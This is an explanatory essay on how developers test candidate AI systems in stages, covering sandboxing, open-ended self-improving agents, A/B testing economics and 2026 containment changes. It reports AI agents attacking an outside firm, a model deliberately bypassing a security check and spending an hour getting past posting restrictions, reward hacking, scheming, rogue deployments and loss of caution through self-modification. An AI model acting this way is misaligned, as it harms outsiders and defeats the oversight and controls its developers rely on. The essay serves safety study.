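# The safety of testing candidate AI systems in the real world, and the cost of refusing to test

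## What testing a candidate AI system involves

Developers test a new AI system by giving it tasks and observing what it does. This is their main source of evidence on whether the system works and is safe to use, because nobody can yet reliably predict how a large AI model will behave by inspecting its weights, the billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Testing can also cause harm, because a faulty system can do damage before its developer finds the fault. Developers can lower that risk by rejecting some systems without testing them, but they will then sometimes reject a good one.

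A candidate system is an AI system or design that someone is considering for use but has not yet accepted. Real-world testing means running a candidate where its actions can affect people, property or computer systems outside the test. In principle, a candidate reaches real-world testing only after several stages in more sheltered settings, but in practice the boundary is less clear than the definition suggests.

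### From idea to release

Suppose the candidate is a coding agent that would write, run and repair software for hours without supervision. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps on its own towards a goal. The candidate begins as a proposal. Before any testing, the developer decides which candidates to test at all, a step called screening. There is nothing to run yet, so the candidate can't access any systems or harm anyone, and the only possible loss is that the developer rejects a good idea.

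Training comes next. A model that learns only by predicting text takes no actions during training. But developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. A coding agent attempts tasks by running code, so it is already acting on computers before what anyone would call testing begins. What it can reach depends on how well the developer has isolated those computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response after its agents attacked the model-hosting firm Hugging Face in July 2026. The company suspended research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then decided workload by workload which could resume. Until then, its monitoring had not covered every run that used tools. The people at risk during training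 are therefore the developer's staff and any outsiders whose systems the training computers can reach.

Training also creates a danger that someone may steal the weights, whether or not the candidate itself does anything. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, made this point in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which argues that training is much harder to reverse than use. A company that stops using a model, or closes public access to it, ends the risks of that use, but a thief can still take the weights of a finished model that nobody is running.

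Testers then place the agent in an isolated environment, usually a sandbox, which is a restricted part of a computer with a fixed allotment of memory and storage and typically no network connection. The agent can reach the files and imitation services the testers have put there. It cannot harm outsiders as long as the sandbox contains it, which depends on people setting the sandbox up correctly. Dan Lahav, the head of the testing firm Irregular, told Bloomberg that a configuration error had given models internet access during security evaluations, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The firm corrected the error the same day.

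Some abilities are hard to observe offline. A coding agent has to look up documentation, install other people's software and work with live websites, so testers eventually give it internet access. It can then reach any computer that accepts a connection, and it might harm strangers who do not know about the test and have not agreed to take part.

If the results are good, the company's own engineers start to use the agent for real work, which gives it access to source code, internal servers and colleagues' running jobs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will always use their most advanced systems internally first, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers increasingly rely on such models for AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that a model used internally is often configured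 differently from the public version and has more privileged access, with no outside scrutiny, whereas a drug company must send the American regulator its trial protocols and results before and during testing.

The developer bears most, but not all, of the risk of internal use. METR examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made such a deployment highly robust, but expected that to change within months. The companies supplied much of the evidence and could redact it or leave the exercise silently, so the finding may well understate the risk.

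The next step is a pilot with a few users. When OpenAI was testing Aardvark, a tool that searches software for security gaps, developers had to apply for access, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Participants in a pilot have volunteered, but the candidate can reach their products and data, and a mistake can hurt them or their customers.

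Public release exposes the candidate to everyone, including people who want to misuse it, and lets it reach whatever its users connect it to. Release comes in degrees. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, gated access, and hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers. If something goes wrong, a developer can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. According to the same paper, a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, cannot rule out unknown risks. Developers therefore learn some things about the system only after release, when the public is testing it without knowing.

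A candidate can also go back to an earlier stage of testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model began to do things that the company's evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model further, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

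### Two ways of being wrong

A developer deciding whether to test a candidate can make two errors. The developer can run a harmful test, in which the candidate damages someone or something outside the test. Or the developer can make a wrongful rejection, screening out a candidate that would have proved capable and safe enough to use.

| | Good candidate (capable and safe enough) | Harmful candidate |
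|---|---|---|
| **Tested** | The developer gains a useful system | Harmful test, unless containment holds |
| **Rejected** | Wrongful rejection | The developer avoids the harm |

Containment means the technical and organisational limits on what a system under test can reach. When it holds, a harmful candidate does not harm outsiders, and the developer learns something about the fault. The table omits candidates that don't work but hurt nobody, which may be the most common kind. Testing them wastes time and money.

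A harmful test is easier to notice than a wrongful rejection, because it has victims, is recorded in logs and is sometimes reported in the news. When a developer wrongly rejects a candidate, nobody runs it, so there is no evidence of the mistake. A developer who makes this error every week may never find out.

A real candidate can have both good and harmful effects. The long-running model that OpenAI had to pause had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. If OpenAI had rejected the model at the outset, it would have avoided the misbehaviour but also lost the mathematical result. Whether a candidate is good or harmful depends partly on the safeguards around it at the time, and a developer can change both the candidate and its safeguards.

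### Foolish-looking and dangerous-looking ideas

People who reject a proposal often call it crazy, which can mean either that it seems unlikely to work or that it seems likely to do harm, whether it works or fails. To judge whether it will work, a reviewer asks whether the mechanism makes sense. Judging the potential for harm requires asking what the system could reach and what it might do there.

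An idea for an AI system can look foolish or sensible, and harmless or dangerous, in any combination. For example, a hypothetical proposal to answer legal questions with a few hundred hand-written grammar rules, on a laptop with no network connection, looks foolish but harmless, because the worst likely outcome of testing it is a wasted month.

A new learning-rate schedule, a rule for how fast a model's weights change over the course of training, is an example of an idea that looks promising and harmless. OpenAI's long-running model devised one for a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The schedule brought a large improvement, and later record-setting entries drew on it.

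Astra, an OpenAI model, looked both promising and dangerous because of its cyber capability. In August 2026, before its release, OpenAI said that early evaluations were strong enough that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, a level that includes devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

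EURISKO is an old example of the remaining combination, foolish and dangerous. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote the program around 1980 to search for new rules of thumb, and it could revise its own. Some three decades later, a forum post, *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, proposed rebuilding it but questioned whether the original had been a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its questioner's body language. One reply raised a different objection, compatible with that doubt: this approach did not lead to "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is safe for humanity.

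Judging whether an idea will work affects judging whether it is safe. If an idea will probably fail, any harm that could come only from its success is also improbable, so a reviewer may approve it as harmless. But if the reviewer is wrong and the idea works, the reassurance about safety was wrong for the same reason. A foolish-looking idea therefore deserves a second look on safety if it has a great deal of reach, but hardly needs one if it has none.

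### Flawed systems and misaligned systems

A system can do harm in a test because it is flawed, meaning that it pursues the aim its developers gave it but makes mistakes, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or uses means they did not intend. A flawed coding agent asked to speed up a slow database may delete records that it mistakes for temporary copies, while a misaligned one may tamper with the clock that measures the speed. AI researchers call the second behaviour reward hacking, and training can produce it without malice from anyone, because the tampering earned a high score.

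OpenAI reports examples of both kinds. When its long-running model found its commands hanging, it issued an instruction to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the instruction timed out before taking effect. OpenAI classifies this as a misaligned action, though it seems more like clumsiness. In another episode, which is harder to excuse, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful private answers. It tried to obtain them, deliberately bypassing a security check, and stated its purpose openly in its written reasoning.

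The design of a test depends on whether the system might be flawed or misaligned. A barrier with one weak spot will usually stop a flawed system, because a mistake would have to hit that spot by chance, but a misaligned system that keeps trying can find it. Earlier OpenAI models mostly gave up and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while the long-running model often did not. A system might also be scheming, the term *AI Behind Closed Doors* uses for pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. Such a system might behave well for as long as the test lasts.

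In practice, flaws and wayward aims can overlap. The model made the learning-rate schedule public because of confusion over instructions. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's rules told entrants to post on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules and spent an hour getting past the restrictions that blocked it, which is worse than the flaw of being confused about whose instructions count. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer, so some of what looks like a wayward aim may start with a forgotten instruction.

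### The assumption that tests are harmless

A 2009 forum comment stated the usual view among programmers at the time, that testing software is harmless because developers do it offline, in a test harness or a sandbox. In the same debate, a defender of this view found it hard to believe that a society clever enough to build machine intelligence could not also build a box to test it in, since people already build prisons that mostly hold other people. An opponent replied that the system might escape during the test.

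The assumption that a test stays contained was reasonable for the programs of 2009. A program that sorts photographs only produces labels for a person to read. Agents that use tools put the assumption in doubt, first of all because the test has to include the tools. A tester who removes them all learns little about how the agent will behave with them, but each tool left in place is a possible route out of the test. OpenAI concedes that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. This gap gives every developer a reason to make tests more realistic, which usually means making them more connected.

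Long tests are also difficult because an agent may run for hours or days, and each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome no one would have approved. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) includes an interview with Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, conducted after the Hugging Face attack. Alabi faulted OpenAI for relying on a single assessment made at the start of the test. He thought a long task creates new risk as it proceeds, and that testers should reassess the risk whenever the agent gains a new capability.

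Stopping a test does not always undo its effects, either. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contest entry from GitHub, but other contestants had already read it and built on it. The result was only a faster way to train a small model. The consequences would have been more serious if the test had released stolen data or dangerous software.

The optimists of 2009 expected intelligent machines to act as guards as well as be confined, and they may still prove right about this. OpenAI now expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. METR says that testing just before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer. It compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens, which need strong security long before a laboratory has a product.

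There are three positions on how developers should test candidate systems. Advocates of wide testing would try many candidates, including those that look foolish, because they doubt that anyone can predict which will succeed. Advocates of staged testing would keep a candidate contained and increase its exposure in steps, with each step depending on the results of the last. Others hold that developers should not test some systems at all, because the first test could do irreversible harm.

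## The case for testing widely, including ideas that look foolish

Advocates of wide testing argue that early versions of a good idea often look unlike the finished thing, so a developer who tests only the most promising candidates will unknowingly reject many good ones. Researchers who study open-ended search (search without a fixed end point) have tested this claim on simulated robots and coding agents. Economists reached similar advice by asking how a company should divide its test users among ideas when a few of those ideas account for most of the value. Critics of precautionary regulation add the moral argument that people suffer when something useful arrives late.

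### How a search for the best candidate gets stuck

A developer might improve a program by testing several variants of the current version, keeping whichever version scores highest, and repeating the process from there. She never accepts a lower score, so she eventually reaches a version that every small change makes worse, which computer scientists call a local optimum. A far better program may exist, but if she can reach it only through versions that score lower than the one she has, she will discard those versions and remain stuck.

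*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out, to illustrate how a score can mislead. A person who judges each move by how far their fingers have come out will always pull, but to escape they must first push their fingers further in. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when the score points away from the solution, and they call the intermediate steps that a solution depends on "stepping stones". As a rule of thumb, they expect more ambitious goals to be more deceptive. A score that works well for making small improvements to an existing product may therefore mislead people building the first version of something new.

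A well-known example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. In slides for a workshop on innovation, Stanley describes an attempt to deliberately breed a skull that visitors had already produced, using a program that favoured the pictures most like it. After 30,000 generations, the typical best results were terrible. He thinks a better measure of resemblance would have made them even worse, because the pictures that led to the skull did not look like skulls, and visitors had chosen them for other reasons. The test is slightly odd, since the visitors had never aimed at a skull either. Nobody needs to recreate one particular picture, and a test with a real goal is more informative.

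### The maze experiment

Lehman and Stanley ran such a test with simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. A small neural network steered each robot. An evolutionary program selected some of the networks, changed them at random and tested the offspring. It tested up to 250,000 robots in a run.

One version of the program gave robots higher scores the closer they ended to the goal, measured in a straight line. Another version, called novelty search, ignored the goal. It kept an archive of places where earlier robots had ended and favoured robots that stopped somewhere new. A third version selected robots at random. The other settings were identical.

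| Runs that solved the maze | Favouring nearness to the goal | Novelty search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

Both methods always solved the medium maze, but novelty search needed about a third as many robots. The hard maze had dead ends that were close to the goal in a straight line. Robots bred for nearness to the goal crowded into them, and selecting for nearness did no better than chance. Novelty search stopped rewarding robots for reaching a dead end once a few had been there, so the search moved on. Novelty search also produced better walkers when Lehman and Stanley tried it on a simulated two-legged robot.

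In the last row of the table, where the maze had lost two outer walls, novelty search failed in 95 runs out of 100. A robot could wander into the empty space around the maze and stop somewhere new every time, without learning anything about mazes. The method also did much worse in the enclosed maze, with 11 successes in 40, when Lehman and Stanley defined a new behaviour as a new distance from the goal instead of a new place. Novelty search therefore depends on a limited space of possible behaviours and a sensible definition of what counts as different. The space of possible AI designs is probably more like the open maze than the enclosed one, so a developer who tested every odd idea could go on for ever.

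When novelty search solved the hard maze, it took about 35,000 robots on average. Testing that many is reasonable when each failure takes a moment of computer time and hurts nobody.

### Keeping the weaker candidates

Few developers can ignore their goal altogether, because they need a system that works. But they can measure every candidate against the goal and still keep those that score badly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a self-improving coding agent this way in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs aren't feasible in practice, so the Darwin version relies on experiments.

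The system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and code that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts ten tasks, and the system discards it if it can no longer edit code. Otherwise, the agent attempts fifty more tasks and joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

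After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of repair jobs from real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language model stayed the same throughout, and the gains came from better editing tools and procedures, such as making several attempts and choosing the best.

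To find out how much the archive contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the system without it. One that always built on its own latest working version reached only 23.0% on SWE-bench and made no progress on Polyglot. Few engineers would choose such a poor strategy, so a fairer comparison is with a version that always branched from the best agent so far, which reached 39.7% on SWE-bench. Keeping weaker candidates available to build on therefore added about ten percentage points on SWE-bench and eight on the Polyglot subset.

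Those points may have come from keeping agents that scored lower than their parents. The winning agent had two such ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56. A developer who discarded every such agent would have ended the winner's line at round 4.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, so some of the gap on SWE-bench may be luck. The improvements also transferred unevenly to other language models. With a newer model, the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, while the original agent solved 19.0%. With other models, the agent that had evolved on Polyglot scored only about one point higher than the original.

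The Darwin Gödel Machine also rejects many candidates. Only 51.3% of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, and the rest went no further. But the system rejects candidates after a short test shows that they don't work, whereas a developer who screens proposals has to reject the ones that look unlikely to work. For candidates that are safe to run and need few resources, the short test seems clearly better.

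### Why a candidate's own score is a poor guide

The Darwin Gödel Machine still favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that a good coder will also be good at improving its own code. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption by comparing an agent's score with the best score any of its descendants later achieved.

They expressed the match as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot. They also examined SICA, an older self-improving agent that uses the best agent from each round to make the next improvement (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). Its correlations were 0.444 on the SWE-bench subset and 0.274 on Polyglot. An agent's own score therefore only weakly predicts how well its descendants will do. Some high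 scorers never produced a better agent, and some mediocre agents had strong descendants.

Wang and colleagues proposed judging an agent by its whole family. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "clade" for an ancestor together with all its descendants, and their estimate of an agent's promise is the success rate of its clade:

promise of agent *a* = tasks passed by *a* and its descendants ÷ tasks attempted by *a* and its descendants

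Suppose one agent passes 12 tasks out of 20, but its offspring pass only 20 out of 80. Together they pass 32 out of 100, which is the agent's promise. Another agent passes only 8 out of 20, but its offspring pass 48 out of 80, so its promise is 56 out of 100. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to choose the first agent, other things being equal, while the new method would tend to choose the second.

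This estimate correlated at 0.778 with the best later score on SWE-bench and at 0.626 on Polyglot, even after the researchers removed the results that would have revealed the answer. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the advantage on SWE-bench is smaller (0.512 against SICA's 0.444), so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Wang and colleagues then ran all three methods from the same starting agent, which solved 40% of the SWE-bench subset. Their own method reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%. The gaps were small, at 34, 32 and 30 solved tasks out of 60, and SICA had run into repeated errors partway through. The methods differed more in computer time, with Wang and colleagues' method using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231. The archive also looks less important here than in the earlier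 experiments, where it beat best-first selection by ten points.

Language models may have seen SWE-bench tasks during training, so Wang and colleagues also tested their best agent on a newer set, SWE-Bench-Live Lite. The agent solved 27.0% of the tasks, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader.

Developers cannot use the family estimate to screen proposals that exist only on paper, because calculating it requires descendants. If a candidate's promise shows mainly in what people later build from it, developers have to give odd candidates a trial and a few rounds of improvement before judging them. The same reasoning justifies ending tests on a line whose descendants keep failing.

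In the systems described so far, people wrote the rules of the search, such as how to pick a parent and what to keep. *Hyperagents* (2026) relaxes this by letting the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) attributes gains across several domains to this approach. If those gains hold up, the case for open-ended search extends beyond coding.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

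A company with many ideas and limited capacity for testing has to choose between testing a few ideas thoroughly and testing many roughly. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that the right choice depends on how unequal the ideas are in value.

An A/B test shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with users who have not seen it. *A/B Testing* (2018), an earlier draft by the same economists, models a company with a fixed number of users to divide among its ideas. The random error in a test's result is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of users in the test, so quadrupling the number of users halves the error. After the tests, the company adopts every idea whose expected value, given its result, is positive.

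If a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, even a rough test will reveal them, and the finer distinctions that a large test could draw matter little by comparison. The conventional advice to run large tests depends on no idea being vastly better than the rest. When most ideas have small effects, a rough test can't distinguish a good idea from a bad one, so the company would make the same decision with or without it. The first few users therefore add almost nothing, and the test becomes useful only when it is large.

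The dividing line depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly ideas become rarer as their effects become larger. In the model, the chance that an idea has an effect larger than *x* is, for large *x*, roughly proportional to

*x*^(−α)

so that ideas with twice the effect are 2^α times as rare. A small α means a fat tail, with more extreme ideas. Azevedo and colleagues prove that many small tests are best when α is below 3 and that a few large ones are best when α is above 3, provided that users are scarce and the average idea is slightly harmful. Put in words, wide testing wins if ideas that are twice as good are less than eight times as rare.

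The number 3 may seem arbitrary, but a short argument explains it. Suppose the company adopts an idea only if the result is several times larger than the random error. It will then catch nearly all the ideas whose true effect exceeds some multiple of 1/√*n*. Adding up the value of those ideas gives a total proportional to *n*^((α−1)/2), and the value of one additional user is therefore proportional to

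*n*^((α−3)/2)

If α is above 3, the exponent is positive, so each new user in a test adds more value than the one before, and the company should concentrate its users in fewer tests. If α is below 3, the exponent is negative, so the first users in each test add the most value, and the company should spread its users over all its ideas.

When α = 2, the value of a test grows with √*n*. If the company divides the same users among four times as many ideas, each test has a quarter of the users and half the value, but there are four times as many tests, so the total value doubles. When α = 5, the value of a test grows with *n*², and the same division cuts the total value to a quarter.

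Azevedo and colleagues estimated the tail from about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing and found a value of α between 1 and 2, well within the range where wide testing is the better strategy. The newsletter article *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes their finding that the top 2% of ideas had produced 74.8% of the gains. Bing's average test, with some 20 million users, was larger than it needed to be. The economists calculated that the company could run 20% more experiments if it stopped filtering out ideas beforehand, and that its gains would rise almost in proportion. Bing's experimenters also had little faith in the filter, because they had concluded from experience that they were poor at judging the value of ideas.

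This is the best quantitative argument against screening, and it comes from a real company's records. But those records cover only ideas that had already passed Bing's triage. The calculation applies to the discarded ideas only if they are about as good as the ones that passed, and nobody can know that without testing some of them. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extrapolating the results, especially to newer products or quite different fields.

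The larger difficulty for AI is that the model leaves out the effects of the test itself. This is reasonable for a search engine, because a bad page layout irritates some users for a week, while a good one may serve everyone for years. Small tests of a search engine are also safe, since a change shown to one user in a hundred can't annoy the rest.

A test of an AI agent with internet access may expose many outsiders even if it has few users. The mathematics also allows fat tails in both directions, so where a few ideas are wonderful, a few may be terrible. That possibility gives Bing another reason to run many small tests, which catch terrible ideas early, but it is a reason for caution when a terrible idea can do most of its harm in the first test.

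### The cost of delay

Opponents of precaution also worry about wrongful rejections, but they measure the harm in lives lost. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, compares two policies for new technology. Under the precautionary principle, the government limits or bans a technology in advance if its risks seem too great. Under "permissionless innovation", which the article favours, developers may go ahead, and the authorities intervene after something has gone wrong.

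Wrongful rejections are harder to notice than harmful tests. The article's main historical example is misoprostol, a drug for stomach ulcers that American regulators were slow to approve in the 1980s. The authors put the resulting deaths at up to 15,000. They also discuss driverless cars, noting that about 40,000 people died on American roads in 2016 and citing a model in which a regulatory delay of 5% would cause 15,500 additional deaths and a delay of 25% would cause 112,400. The authors are addressing lawmakers, but a developer who rejects a candidate AI system out of caution may cause the same kind of invisible loss.

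These figures are persuasive only if the delayed product works. Misoprostol did, so people can now estimate the harm its delay caused, but a fair count would also include drugs that turned out to be dangerous and that a slow regulator kept from patients. The estimate for driverless cars assumes they will be much safer than human drivers, which is what testing is meant to find out. These examples therefore support fast, early testing more than they support skipping safety checks.

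The policy also depends on being able to remedy harm afterwards. The article relies on product liability, insurance and the courts, which work when victims can identify the responsible company and money can compensate them. Neither condition is certain when an agent causes irreversible harm. The article partly accepts this point, allowing targeted legal limits for "truly hard problems" and saying that killer robots and threats to human existence may need stricter control. It was also written in the late 2010s about narrow tools such as photo classifiers, and it treated self-directing AI as still far away. Agents that attack an outside company during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, fit the article's exceptions better than its general rule.

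### Creativity and control

A developer who looks for surprising behaviour has to give up some ability to predict what a candidate will do. Novelty search rewards behaviours that no earlier candidate has shown, so nobody can have checked whether they are safe. In the maze, the worst surprise is a robot in an unexpected corner, but an agent that rewrites its own code can go wrong in more serious ways.

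Zhang and colleagues describe how their system could become less careful without anyone choosing that. It selects agents by their scores on coding tasks, which don't measure everything people want from an agent. Suppose an agent removes a confirmation step that slowed it down before it deleted files. Its score goes up, so it is more likely to become a parent, and its offspring inherit the change. Later agents build more features on top of it. After many generations, the system is much less careful, and its code may have become too complicated for a person to find the cause. Some researchers call this kind of drift misevolution.

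Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents, whose changes mostly concerned coding. This is mildly reassuring, but a loss of caution would not lower an agent's score on a benchmark that measures only coding, so the developers have to check for it separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety to the system's selection criteria, or keeping one part of the program that the agent cannot change, so that this part can evaluate and halt the rest.

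How far this can go depends on how much of the search people still control. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its own rules for choosing parents or keeping an archive. *Hyperagents* moves part of the improvement process into code that the system can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task, so a developer who has tested it can't be sure that the version now running is the one they tested.

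Still, a search can be both controlled and creative. In the maze experiment, novelty search succeeded in almost every run with the outer walls in place and in hardly any without them. The walls kept the search from wasting time on differences that didn't matter. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps odd candidates available as parents and also gives the developers a record of every change, so they can trace a fault to its origin and go back to an earlier version.

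Most of these searches also ran in isolation. The robots existed only in simulation. Zhang and colleagues confined their agents to sandboxes with time limits and little network access, and Wang and colleagues also fully sandboxed their system. The Bing experiments involved the public but changed only a search page. The results are therefore good evidence for testing foolish-looking ideas in containment, but much weaker evidence for testing them where they can affect outsiders. Zhang and colleagues did not use their evolved agents in real software projects, and they discourage others from running them outside a sandbox.

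## The case for testing in stages and under containment

Advocates of staged testing would let a developer test almost any candidate, including one that looks foolish, as long as its access starts small and expands only after good results. The leading AI companies and the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, now follow some version of this policy. European law applies similar conditions to certain tests on the public.

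Testing in stages and under containment appeals to people who worry about wrongful rejections as well as those who worry about harmful tests. A contained first trial lets testers try a doubtful idea at little risk, and a rejection at a later stage need not be final. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and tended to press on with tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company still hopes to build later models on the same base, which would preserve much of the work.

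### What a safe stage requires

Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, drawing on an article by Ava Callegari, sets out a scheme for testing agents at several levels of access. A coding agent that works for hours without supervision would first work on simulated networks, with copies of real services and invented targets. It would then move to a closely observed environment with decoy data and authorised destinations. Testers would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, and only to those on an explicit list, with human approval for some actions.

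If exposure is small enough, a developer can test even a candidate it knows is dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 exercises that deliberately offered opportunities to cheat. They placed it in scenarios resembling that summer's incidents, with another language model making up the result of every action, so nothing happened outside the simulation. The model tried to escape its simulated confinement and attack imaginary companies. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same scenarios. The researchers learned that this kind of training can make a model dangerous, and they put no outsiders at risk.

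The effects of a stage should also be reversible. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to game its scoring, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. A developer can restore a model's earlier weights but can't take back an email the model has sent or a program that strangers have installed. Such actions belong in a late stage or need a person's approval each time.

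Someone has to watch the test while it is running. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained that the earliest of Anthropic's incidents, in April 2026, had gone undetected for about three months. Two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic started the review that found the incident.

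The person watching also needs a way to stop the test. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI can now halt a research run's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Deciding to give the command takes longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent can do a great deal in an hour, so the test's exposure should still be kept small even when a stop command takes effect quickly.

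Finally, the developer needs a rule for moving to the next stage, preferably one written before the results come in. The rule has to say how many trials are enough. If a fault appears in a proportion *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that a stage of *n* runs shows no sign of it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a fault appears in one run out of twelve, close to the rate in the AI Security Institute's own incident, where agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. A stage of ten runs would have a 42% chance of missing the fault, and a stage of fifty about a 1% chance. For a fault that appears once in a thousand runs, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3,000 runs. The developer must therefore decide which faults would be intolerable at the next stage and make the current one long enough to catch them.

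Such rules can also specify which safeguards are required. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development.

### How testers changed their practice in 2026

The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people in a test. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it, so containment had not failed. In effect, the testers had started at a late stage. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) lists the changes it promised to make before resuming. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the institute tightened control of internet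 access, introduced monitoring during the tests and reconsidered the design of the evaluations and their environments. It has resumed most of its evaluations but regards this work as only a first phase.

Anthropic announced its own changes on 31 August. It had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It resumed both with new safeguards after concluding that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection. The company now asks outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow certain rules. By default, a cyber test has no internet access, and the tester checks this before every evaluation. The tester also confirms that the task has a solution, because agents that face an impossible task often look for a way round it. Instructions must state what is out of bounds, and a monitor must end any run that breaks those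 limits.

The company treated its training exercises in a similar way. It paused the riskier ones for several weeks, then let most of them resume and kept the rest on hold until a person could review them or better monitoring was ready. In April, it had frozen changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the exercises. Each repaired exercise had to pass a new review before it could return. Specific conditions for resuming particular pieces of work are more useful than a general promise to be careful.

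In *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, Mrinmay Dey of Reuters judged Anthropic's response narrower than that of OpenAI, which had slowed much of its model development. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Staging can thus apply to the size of a training run as well as to the access a finished model receives.

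In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out three stages, with a safety review before a model can advance.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' work, company systems and more of the internet | The model's alignment, live monitoring and limits in the surrounding system |
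| External release | Customers' computers and data | The model's alignment and limits in the surrounding system |

As the model gains access, the company relies less on containment and more on the model behaving as intended. The early stages therefore have to produce good evidence about the model's behaviour, as well as prevent harm while they last.

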